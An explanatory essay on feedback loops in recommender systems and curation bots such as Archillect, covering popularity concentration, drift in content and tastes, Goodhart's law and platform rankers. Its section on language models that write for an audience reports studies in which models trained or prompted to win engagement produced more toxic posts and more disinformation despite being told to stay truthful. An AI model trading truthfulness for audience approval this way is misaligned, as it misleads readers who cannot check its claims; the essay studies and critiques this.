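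In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated both effects with purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. They tested eight recommender systems, retraining each one every month for two simulated years. An "adoption rate", which ranged from 0 to 100%, set how often users chose from the system's 20 recommendations instead of choosing for themselves.

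With the Amazon data, total purchases generally became more concentrated as the adoption rate rose. For one system, the Gini coefficient across products rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Under that system, sales of coffee, the most popular product, were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%. The effect was much smaller with the Last.fm data, where a simple method that recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen spread listening more widely than the other systems did. It also increased purchases of less popular products in the Amazon simulation.

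At the end of the two years, individual choices were more varied at higher adoption rates, clearly for Last.fm but only mildly for Amazon. But when the adoption rate was held fixed, individual variety fell steadily over time in every case. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain comes from comparing adoption rates at a single point in time, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows people's choices.

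The second part of that conclusion goes too far if it means that recommendations caused the fall in variety. Variety also fell when users ignored the recommender system (an adoption rate of zero). When they chose for themselves, 40% of the options came from the most popular items and another 40% from items they had chosen most often before, so the simulation contained a feedback loop even without recommendations. The measure of variety also tends to fall as a person's history gets longer. Someone who has bought five things once each has a perfectly even record, but favourites stand out after a few hundred purchases.

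Concentration across all users rose more slowly as the two-year simulation went on, which suggests it was approaching a limit. There was therefore no sign that a single product would take over completely.

### When loops concentrate attention

A feedback loop is most likely to concentrate attention on a few items when exposure grows at least in proportion to past popularity and when the system chooses popular items because it has too little data on the others. The effect is weaker when new items regularly replace old ones, when people tire of what they see often, or when the system can match less popular items to the people who want them.

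The effect of popularity information also depends on how similar people's tastes are. Aridor and colleagues cite a field experiment by Catherine Tucker and Juanjuan Zhang (2011), in which this information favoured the leading products when people had similar preferences but could help niche products when preferences differed. A curation bot that shows the same stream to everyone may lose this benefit for niche items.

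For Archillect, early luck would be more likely to have a lasting effect through keywords than through individual images. The bot constantly posted new images, so one lucky image could not dominate the feed, but a keyword could remain in use for years. Because the bot expanded its search from successful keywords, a lucky one could gain more posts and bring in similar keywords, which might make its attention grow more than proportionally. If the bot ranked keywords by their average like rate and occasionally retried weak ones, early luck would have mattered much less. Pak never published how often each keyword appeared, so nobody can tell from the follower numbers which of these happened.

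## How the loop moves the content and the followers' tastes

Early luck can leave a feed stuck on one subject, but a feedback loop can also keep the feed's content changing. Drift is a gradual shift in the content a bot selects, or in its followers' tastes, away from where they started.

### Three changes that produce similar figures

Suppose a bot posts more images of bodies every month, and its operator sees the likes for them rise. The bot's selection may have moved towards something its followers always liked. The followers may have come to enjoy what they kept seeing. Or people who disliked the images may have left, and people who like them may have taken their place.

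The archive of posts will show whether the selection moved. To tell changed tastes from a changed audience, the operator needs reactions from the same people at two dates. In January, the operator could set aside 200 images of bodies, split them at random, and have the bot post one half at once and the other half in December. If the network shows who liked each post, the results might look like this:

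| What changed | Like rate among all followers, January to December | Like rate among people who followed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bot's selection | 4% to 4% | 4% to 4% |
| The followers' tastes | 4% to 6% | 4% to 6% |
| Who follows | 4% to 6% | 6% to 6% |

In the last row, half of January's followers like 6% of the images and half like 2%. Those who like 2% leave, and newcomers who like 6% replace them. The overall like rate rises from 4% to 6%, although nobody's taste has changed. The operator has to compare the remaining followers' like rate with their own rate in January, because comparing it with January's overall rate would make a change in audience look like a change in taste.

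A growing reputation could also raise the like rate. To check for this, the bot could post a second set of images on an unrelated subject, such as bridges, on the same two dates. If likes for bridges rise just as much, the cause is probably not a new interest in bodies.

### How "abstract" led to images of bodies

In Archillect's best-known episode of drift, the content it selected changed. Pak told VICE that the bot started with the keyword "abstract", went on to "sphere" and then "round", and ended up filling the feed with images of women's bodies. Pak reset the bot and found ways to block such images, which made the algorithm much more complicated.

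Each step was small. Many abstract images contain spheres, spheres are round, and people describe many other things as round. Suppose half the images for each new subject also fit the one before it, and the like rate is 4% for "abstract", 4.5% for "sphere", 5% for "round" and 6% for bodies. Every step raises the like rate, but if the overlaps are independent, only a quarter of the images for "round" fit "abstract", and only an eighth of the images of bodies do.

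Comparing the rate of likes with the starting rate would not have stopped the bot, because 6% is higher than the initial 4%. The bot would have had to compare the content instead. A rule that at least 30% of a new keyword's images must also fit "abstract" would have accepted "sphere" and rejected "round".

The followers' tastes need not have changed during this episode. The followers may have liked images of bodies from the start, and the bot may have needed three steps to reach such images. A bot that tries several related keywords and keeps the best will tend to move towards the most-liked content it can reach.

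Pak also said that about 60% of the posts were not to Pak's taste, yet did better than the ones Pak would have shared. This is weaker evidence of drift. Pak had steered the bot towards "high-brow visual art" early on but gave it more freedom in the months before the interview, which may explain some of the difference between Pak's taste and the feed. There is also no earlier figure to compare with the 60%.

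Sexualised images still appeared occasionally when Archillect had 2.4 million followers, according to the online magazine Input. Followers responded with jokes about the bot. Kyle Machulis, a developer of sex technology, told the magazine that such reactions make similar posts more likely. He also suggested that a bot that selects black-and-white images and shiny surfaces would find latex clothing anyway. In that case, the bot's visual style would produce the images even if followers had no special liking for bodies.

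Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist at Boise State University, warned that people read more into the bot's occasional misfires than the data support. The magazine gives no count of the misfires, and Pak did not respond to it. If misfires made up the same small share of the feed every year, they would not be drift.

### When the audience changes

A bot's audience can change greatly even if few people leave. Archillect had 31,000 Twitter followers when VICE wrote about it and 2.4 million when Input did, so the earlier followers made up at most 1.3% of the later audience. Most of the people whose likes guided the bot were new by then, but it is unknown whether their tastes differed from those of the earlier followers.

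Departures can change the makeup of an audience even if it doesn't grow. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that respond to their own output. In one example, a platform has 495 users in one group and 505 in another. At each step, each user in the smaller group has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and each user in the larger group has a 50% chance. As in the sampling loop that Pagan and colleagues simulated, users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share.

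If p is the smaller group's share, 40% of its members stay, and it also supplies a fraction p of the replacements for everyone who left. Its expected share at the next step is

$$p' = 0.4p + p\,\bigl(0.6p + 0.5(1-p)\bigr) = p\,(0.9 + 0.1p)$$

The share falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten steps and 11% after twenty. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the population as settling at a biased balance, but with these fixed probabilities the expected share keeps falling towards zero. This would happen even if the group started with a large majority, because its members leave more often.

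The speed depends on the difference between the two groups' leaving rates, which is ten percentage points per step here. If 6% of one group and 5% of the other left each month, the fall from 49.5% to 26% would take more than eight years. For a fast-growing account like Archillect, who joins probably matters much more than who leaves.

### A model in which clicks strengthen interest

The tastes of a person who stays may also change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models how one user's interests respond to what a recommender system shows. The user's interest in item a at time t is μₜ(a), where an item can be a single picture or a whole category. The probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1.

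In their simulation, interest changes only when the system shows the item:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) - \mu_t(a) = \begin{cases} \delta(a) & \text{if the user clicks} \\ -\delta(a) & \text{if the user ignores it} \end{cases}$$

The number δ(a) sets how strongly each showing changes the user's interest. If it is positive and the user is more likely than not to click, interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. With δ = 0.01, a typical user takes about 280 showings to go from a 73% chance of clicking to 95%. A user who starts at 27% falls to 5% in about the same number of showings.

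Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of degeneracy, using the total distance between the user's current interests and the original ones. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 = \infty$$

In words, the distance will at some point exceed any limit one cares to name, though it may shrink again in between. Interests are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

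$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 = \infty$$

so that the distance passes any limit and eventually stays beyond it. Weak degeneracy only requires that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further and that interest below it always has a chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single step exceeds a fixed size, and that very high interest rises, and very low interest falls, by more than some minimum amount on average.

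Weak degeneracy can be mild. If δ is −0.01, a click lowers interest, as if the user had had enough. Interest then keeps returning to zero and spends nearly all its time within about 0.3 of it. It still counts as weakly degenerate because an extremely long run of chance outcomes will eventually take it past any limit.

The simulation draws δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half its items are self-correcting in this way. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but their theorem supports this only for items with a positive δ. The mistake probably does not affect the order of the results below, since a system that optimises for clicks will end up serving items whose interest keeps growing.

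### Why accurate predictions speed up the change

Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps and 30 runs. The table lists them from fastest to slowest degeneration.

| Selection rule | What it serves |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The items with the highest δ, which it knows exactly |
| Oracle | The items with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
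| Thompson sampling | The items that come out highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each |
| Upper confidence bound | Items it has never shown, then those with the highest average click rate plus an allowance for uncertainty |
| Random | Any five items |

Under every rule except random selection, both the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five or so that clicks reinforced most.

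An accurate model speeds this up because it finds the items the user is most likely to click, those clicks strengthen the interests that were already strongest, and the model then shows the same items again. A less accurate model spreads what it shows over more items, so each interest changes less.

Part of the difference in speed comes from how the paper measures distance. Suppose the user clicks everything and each click raises interest by 0.005. After 1,000 steps, a system that always serves the same five items has raised each of those interests by 5, a distance of about 11.2. A random system has raised all 100 interests by about 0.25 each, a distance of 2.5. The total increase is 25 in both cases, so the random system did not influence the user less in total. The measure gives more weight to large increases in a few interests than to small increases in many, which is reasonable for studying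 narrow tastes.

The ordinary oracle caused degeneration more slowly than the optimal one because it had information about the user's current interests but not about which interests could grow fastest. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the ordinary oracle's choices, degeneration sped up, because the oracle sometimes served a fast-growing item that it would otherwise have missed. As they increased the noise further, degeneration slowed, because the showings were spread more widely. A bot that explores a little and then acts on what it finds may therefore change its followers faster than one that never explores.

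New content helps by limiting how often the system repeats any one item. With a fixed pool, the system must keep repeating at least one item indefinitely. In another test, Jiang and colleagues let the pool grow over 10,000 steps while the system served items 50,000 times. The pool reached about 600 items in one version, an average of 83 showings each, and about 50,000 in the other, an average of roughly one.

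Slow growth was enough to stop degeneration under random selection and almost enough under the upper confidence bound. Thompson sampling needed the fast growth. Both oracles still degenerated, because they kept selecting the same items however many new ones arrived.

Archillect had a constant supply of new images, but if followers' interests attached to subjects and the same keywords kept coming back, it would have needed new subjects as well. Its search for related keywords supplied some. Adding subjects this way can keep followers from becoming fixated on one, but it can also move the feed away from its original purpose.

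### One user, unrelated items and no boredom

The model describes a single user and fits poorly with a feed where most people ignore most posts. It gives ignoring a post the same weight as liking one, though ignoring probably matters much less. If a follower has a 4% chance of liking a post, their interest in the model is about −3.2. With a positive δ, each further post lowers it by 0.92δ on average, so followers would lose interest even in a keyword that does well by social network standards. At a 4% like rate, interest would hold steady only if ignoring a post had one twenty-fourth of the effect of liking it.

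The model also assumes that items are independent. If seeing spheres makes people more interested in round things in general, a new keyword starts with some of the interest that earlier keywords built up, so a growing pool offers less protection.

In the model, interest can grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues show that their results carry over to a bounded scale, where interest moves towards one end instead of infinity. Boredom is a bigger problem for the model because it can turn rising interest into falling interest. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) found that listeners' interest in a new song on a streaming service first rose with repeated exposure and then fell. *Ex2Vec* (2023), a follow-up by the same research group, reports that for classic rock the probability of listening fell steadily from the start, perhaps because listeners already knew the music.

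These findings are about hearing the same song again, whereas a bot can post a thousand different pictures of spheres. People may tire of a picture long before they tire of its subject. Still, if interest in a subject eventually falls as people see more of it, strong degeneracy need not occur.

Jiang and colleagues allow for this in a simpler model, in which interest follows

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

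where k and b are constants. Interest settles if k is between −2 and 0 and generally runs away if k is positive. The earlier example of spheres and fog has the same form, with k = −0.5 when followers tire of spheres and k = 0.5 when spheres attract sphere-lovers. Everything depends on the sign of k, which has to come from data.

### Engagement and polarisation

De Pasquale and colleagues use a different rule, in which people move towards whatever they see. A user's opinion x lies between 0 (strong disinterest) and 1 (strong interest), and the system recommends content with a position r on the same scale. The opinion then becomes

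$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,r_t$$

where α is the strength of the influence. The system recommends r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten steps.

To counter this, the system can replace some recommendations with content drawn at random from the whole scale. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 steps, with 200 trials, and found that more random content reduced polarisation but also reduced engagement. The protection is limited because even if a fifth of the recommendations are random, the average recommendation is still 0.9 for users above 0.5 and 0.1 for those below. Opinions settle around those values unless a user crosses 0.5 by chance.

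The trade-off also depends on how the paper measures engagement, which it assumes is proportional to x times r. A user at 0.4 produces no engagement when the system recommends 0, but would produce 0.4 if it recommended 1. Recommending 1 to everybody would therefore produce the most engagement, and all users would end up at 1, with no polarisation. The conflict arises because the system stops recommending 1 to users who start slightly below the middle. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is simplified, since people also react to content that offends or enrages them.

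A curation bot with one stream sends every follower the same content, so it cannot send r = 1 to some and r = 0 to others. The rule then multiplies the difference between any two followers by 1 − α at every step. The model therefore predicts that a bot's followers will grow more alike and move towards the feed, whichever way the feed moves.

### Whether tastes themselves change

Both models assume a rule for how people respond. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that researchers can take such rules from existing work on opinions and psychology or try to learn them from data. Learning them is difficult because people's behaviour can change for a long time while their tastes stay the same.

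*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found in a large randomised experiment that a temporary campaign to promote social good on a platform had lasting effects on engagement. The paper attributes these effects mainly to the recommender system, which learned from what people did during the campaign and then changed the mix of categories in their feeds. An operator who saw only that people remained more active after the campaign might have concluded that it had changed their tastes.

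Asking people how much they enjoy something measures taste more directly. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked paid online participants to rate individual comics from five series on a scale of 1 to 9. Two randomly assigned groups saw the same number of comics from each series, but in a different order. For one series, the average rating differed by 0.57 points between the groups (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84).

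The order of recommendations can therefore change how much people say they enjoy something, in less than 30 minutes. But such a quick effect may reflect passing boredom or a contrast with the previous comic, and nothing suggests that it would last for months. Liu and colleagues chose comics because most people have no strong preferences about them, so the effect could be smaller for subjects people already care about.

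In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm gave more conservative answers about policy and current events than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. The researchers detected no change in party loyalty or in hostility between supporters of the two parties.

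The algorithm also affected whom people followed. Of those who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Even a chronological feed would then have shown them more conservative posts, so the algorithm's influence could continue after it was turned off. This may help explain why people already using the algorithm showed no comparable shift in attitudes when they switched to the chronological feed.

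However, Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off in different groups of people. Most users had the algorithmic feed because it was the default, while the others had chosen the chronological one, and the two groups may respond differently for reasons the survey did not measure.

The researchers surveyed people they had assigned at random, so a changing audience is a much weaker explanation for this result than it would be for a rise in likes. But the result concerns political attitudes, which can change because people learn new information, and a liking for spheres may not change in the same way. The experiment also changed people's entire feed, whereas a curation bot supplies only some of the posts its followers see, so any effect on their tastes is probably smaller.

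## What optimising popularity does to content, with one system or many

Likes are only a proxy for what a bot's followers value, so choosing posts by likes may fill the feed with things they would rather not see. This can happen even without the problems described so far, when followers judge every picture on its merits, every post reaches the same number of people, and nobody's tastes change. The bot also shares its network with other programs and people that optimise their own proxies.

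### A noisy metric and a wrong one

More data reduce the noise that chance adds to a metric, but if the metric measures something other than what its user cares about, more data only make the misleading result more precise.

Suppose 6% of viewers like a photograph of a car crash and 4% like a drawing of a bridge, but most followers would say they prefer the drawing in their feed. Counting ties as half, the photograph gets more likes in about 74% of comparisons with 100 viewers per post, and practically always with 100,000. If the better post is the one followers say they want, the metric's discrimination (the chance that it ranks the better post higher) falls from 0.26 to almost zero as the audience grows.

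Posting both images again would not expose the error. A post that won by luck usually does worse the second time, but the crash image would win again. The operator needs different evidence to discover the problem, such as survey answers.

### Goodhart's law, premise by premise

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. In its popular form, it holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For a curation bot, the argument runs as follows:

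1. The likes on a post depend partly on its value to followers and partly on features that attract likes without adding value, such as shock.
2. The candidates differ in both respects.
3. The bot posts the candidates that it expects to get the most likes.
4. The posts it chooses therefore tend to have more value than average, but also more of the features that merely attract likes. The more candidates it chooses from, the more the likes overstate the value.

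Suppose value and extra appeal are independent, both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and likes are their sum. On average, the best-liked of 10 candidates has a value 1.1 above the mean, and its likes overstate that value by another 1.1. For the best-liked of 1,000 candidates, both figures roughly double to 2.3.

The four steps therefore show that the gap widens, but not that the content gets worse. That conclusion also depends on the premise that the features that attract likes come at the expense of value. Suppose extra appeal varies twice as much as value. If the correlation between the two is −0.4, the best-liked of 1,000 candidates is better than average by about 0.35. If the correlation is −0.6, the best-liked candidate is worse than average by 0.4. The change comes at −0.5, where likes and value are uncorrelated.

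One reply to Goodhart's law is that engagement is often a fair guide to preference. People mostly click "like" on pictures because they enjoy them. Surveys have faults too, since few people answer and some give the answer that sounds best. If likes and value rise together across the posts a bot can find, choosing by likes works better than choosing at random.

This reply is reasonable for ordinary posts. But an optimiser selects for extremes, and two quantities that rise together over most of their range can diverge at the top. For example, a little drama may make a picture more enjoyable, but a lot may make it hard to ignore without making it any more enjoyable.

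### When impulse and considered preference differ

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this separation with a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party eats nearly all of them, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been safer.

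The model splits a person into an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered side, which decides whether to visit the platform. It treats only the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones. The person sees one item after another. While they are interested, each item has an average value of v̄. Viewing any item also means giving up W, the value of what they could have been doing elsewhere. After each item, they remain interested with probability q.

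There is also a probability p that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the person moves on to the next item whether or not they are still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content. The expected net value of a visit, S, and the expected number of items seen, T, are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

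The first part of each formula covers the time when the person is interested. The second covers the items they see afterwards on impulse, which take time and provide no value. If the net value would be negative, the person's considered side keeps them off the platform, and the platform records no engagement.

With v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a person's interest lasts five items on average. The table shows the effect of the platform making its content more moreish. In the last column, each item also becomes more enjoyable, with v̄ rising from 1.5 to 1.5 + p.

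| Moreishness (p) | Items seen by those who visit | Net value if only moreishness changes | Net value if items also become more enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | stays away | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | none | stays away | stays away |

If only moreishness increases, engagement rises while value falls, until people suddenly quit. If the items also become more enjoyable, engagement is a good guide to value up to a moreishness of about 0.55 and a bad one after that. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in both cases, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the person with a net value of zero.

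The platform cannot detect the problem from the length of visits. If people's interest lasts for six items and impulse has no effect, they see six items on average and the net value is 3. If their interest lasts for five items and p is 0.5, they still see six on average, but the net value is only 1.5.

The platform in this model is meant to make its users happy and earns nothing from their lapses. It goes wrong only because it assumes that people do what they want to do. The same could happen to a bot like Archillect, whose creator wanted it to be a source of inspiration.

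But the model measures engagement by the length of a visit, whereas a curation bot counts likes. Liking a post is more deliberate than failing to stop scrolling, so likes may be closer to people's considered preferences. The sudden exit also depends on people knowing in advance what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who always expects to look at five posts but always looks at fifteen could keep coming back long after the net value of visiting had turned negative.

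### What Twitter's ranking selected, and what people wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed.

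Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author was expressing, then said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
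|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A difference of 0.47 standard deviations would move a tweet from the median to roughly the 68th percentile for anger. The tweets the ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents.

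Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. For political tweets, the ranking therefore raised engagement by choosing posts that people said they wanted less. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred its choices. Most of what an image bot posts has nothing to do with politics, so the overall figure is probably the better guide, and it offers some support for treating engagement as a fair proxy for what people want. However, an advantage of 0.06 over a chronological feed is very small for such an elaborate system.

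Milli and colleagues also tested selecting tweets by people's answers instead. From the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preference is therefore also an imperfect proxy if the aim is a less hostile public debate, though a platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets and might find civil ones from the other side.

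The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also examined each tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. But the results were similar when the researchers had a language model judge the tweets' content.

It is less clear whether such a ranking has lasting effects on hostility. Gauthier and colleagues detected none in their experiment on X, and Milli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram with a similar result. But these experiments changed only some users' feeds, so they could not measure what happens when people who write posts learn which posts the ranking promotes. Milli and colleagues point out that such learning may already have made the tweets in their chronological feed angrier.

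### Language models that write for an audience

A bot that only selects content cannot post anything more extreme than what someone else has already made, but a language model that writes its own posts can. In an early demonstration in 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a language model revise its posts to get more engagement, and the posts became more toxic even though nobody had retrained the model.

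In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did retrain their models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are both small and open. They used three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and writing social media posts about news articles. In the last task, the model wrote competing posts about the same article, and twenty simulated readers chose the one they preferred. Another language model played all the readers, each with a different biography. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning posts. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

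After training with text feedback, the models wrote posts about 1,024 new articles. Another language model checked these posts for disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

| Result for social media posts | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before and after training | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage harm, before and after training | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

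The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 188.6% figure is for Qwen alone, whose posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Llama also became more popular with the simulated readers, but its disinformation fell by 29%. The increases in harmful encouragement were only three or four posts. In a sample that people checked, the software had missed four of the ten harmful posts.

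Some of the false claims were small. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

The simulated readers saw only the posts and could not check them against the article, so a more striking number could gain votes without losing any for being false. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers may know the facts and penalise a false post. They tested one result on people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The training therefore had some effect on human preferences, but the test did not cover news posts.

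El and Zou also repeated the training with simulated readers defined by age, education, income and similar traits instead of biographies. With text feedback, disinformation on social media rose by 77% for Qwen and fell by 3% for Llama. With the simpler training method, it fell for both. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages increased with both kinds of simulated reader, so those results are more robust.

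The paper concludes that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment", but its results for social media don't support such a general claim. They show that training for an audience's approval can make a model less truthful when the audience can't check its claims. Whether it does depends on the model, the audience and the training method.

### The platform ranker above the bot

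The platform ranker, which controls the exposure of a bot's posts, has a target of its own.

Documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes how the "For You" feed, the default on the site, ranks posts. It gathers posts from accounts that the user follows and similar posts from elsewhere. A model then uses the user's past engagement to predict the probability of 15 actions for each post:

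- the user likes, replies to, reposts, quotes or shares it
- the user clicks on it, opens its photo, watches its video or lingers on it
- the user visits the author's profile or follows the author
- the user marks it as uninteresting, reports it, or mutes or blocks the author

The post's score is a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i)$$

in which actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights and actions such as blocks and reports have negative ones. The ranker therefore has evidence of dislike that a bot cannot get by counting likes.

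The weights can matter as much as the predictions. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that the code Twitter released in 2023 counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered as 75. Suppose 5% of viewers would like a quiet picture, 0.5% would retweet it and 0.05% would reply. For a provocative picture, the figures are 1%, 0.2% and 1%. With these weights, the provocative picture scores over six times as much as the quiet one, even though only a fifth as many viewers would like it. If a bot posted both, the provocative picture would probably get far more exposure, and might therefore get more likes in total.

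Those weights are out of date. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that X's January 2026 release appeared to include neither the current weights nor the model's training data. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, a larger release in August included the parameters for weighing different signals, but X kept private the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

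In the Leibniz-HBI piece, Gregor Wiedemann argues that a ranker trained on likes, replies and reposts will learn to favour anger, even if no one programs it to. This is his opinion, not a measurement. The Twitter audit makes it plausible, but that study examined an earlier system. The effect on today's feed also depends on how heavily X weights the negative actions.

X's ranker also lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so that one account doesn't fill a user's feed. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* concludes that the more an account posts, the less likely its followers are to see each post. It adds that the average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed. A bot that posted at Archillect's rate would post four to seven times that many. Its posts would compete with each other for a few places, and a good image could fail because the ranker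 predicted that another would do better.

A ranker can lower a post's like rate by showing it to strangers, or raise it by showing it to people who are likely to enjoy it. Suppose 3% of a bot's 100,000 followers would like a picture of a racing car and 6% would like a picture of a mountain. The ranker can use past behaviour to identify many of the people who like cars, so it shows the car to 2,000 followers and 30% of them like it. It has no such data for mountains, so it shows the mountain to 2,000 ordinary followers and 6% like it. The car's like rate is five times as high, even though twice as many followers would like the mountain.

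### Creators who adapt to the ranker

People change what they post when they find out what a ranker favours. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026), published on the music industry site Hypebot after X opened its code, gives musicians and marketers advice on native video, "reply loops" and penalties for links. The guide shows that people study the code for ways to promote their work, but not that the advice works.

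Such advice can work for one account and fail when everyone follows it. Suppose ten accounts share 10,000 views in proportion to their posts' scores. If the scores are equal, each account gets 1,000 views. One account then adds a provocative question to each post, which doubles its score. It now gets 1,818 views and the others get 909 each. When the other nine do the same, each account is back at 1,000, but every post now includes a provocative question. No account can stop on its own without losing views, even if both followers and creators preferred the earlier feed.

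When the first account adapted, the nine that had changed nothing lost 9% of their views. A bot among them would have recorded fewer likes and might have rated its pictures as less appealing than before.

### Automated accounts whose likes enter the count

Some likes come from automated accounts. Public like counts do not separate these from likes by people, so a bot that searches for images by like count will choose an image with 40 likes from people and 100 from automated accounts over one with 100 likes, all from people.

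Automated likes can also lead a ranker to show a post to more people. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated this with data on news, films and music. A group of coordinated accounts interacted with 40 target items in a catalogue of 1,000. The study compared the targets' share of other users' recommendation lists with their share in an otherwise identical run without the coordinated activity.

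| Data | Random recommendations | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by several signals, including popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Films | 0 points | +14.1 points | +15.6 points |
| Music | 0 points | +47.0 points | +39.4 points |

With random recommendations, the coordinated activity made no difference, so the effect depends on the ranker counting that activity as a sign of interest. Lowering the scores of items that received synchronised activity reduced the effect in every case, but making the lists more diverse did not reliably help.

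Li and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated users to real behaviour. They present such manipulation as a possibility and do not estimate how common it is. They also fixed the number of coordinated interactions, and in the music data the effect shrank as the number of ordinary users grew. The same number of interactions would achieve much less on a network with millions of users.

Where it does work, some of the resulting likes are real. People see the post because of the automated likes, and a few of them enjoy it. Deleting the automated likes later would not remove the real ones, so the post would keep part of its advantage.

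### How one system's figures come to depend on another's

The bot, the ranker and the creators each use their figures as evidence of what people want. But the likes on the bot's posts depend on who the ranker shows them to, the ranker learns from reactions to posts that bots and creators chose, and creators judge demand by views, which depend on the ranker. Each system therefore partly measures the others' decisions, and can be part of a feedback loop even if its own choices never directly influence its data.

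Suppose 4% of viewers always like a fog image. Each day, the bot posts 20 fog images, plus ten more for every 40 likes that the average fog image got the day before. The ranker gives each fog image 1,000 views, plus 50 for every fog image that the bot posted the day before, because more posts give it more evidence of interest in fog. If x is the number of fog images and y is the views per image in thousands, then

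$$x_{t+1} = 20 + 10\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 1 + 0.05\,x_t$$

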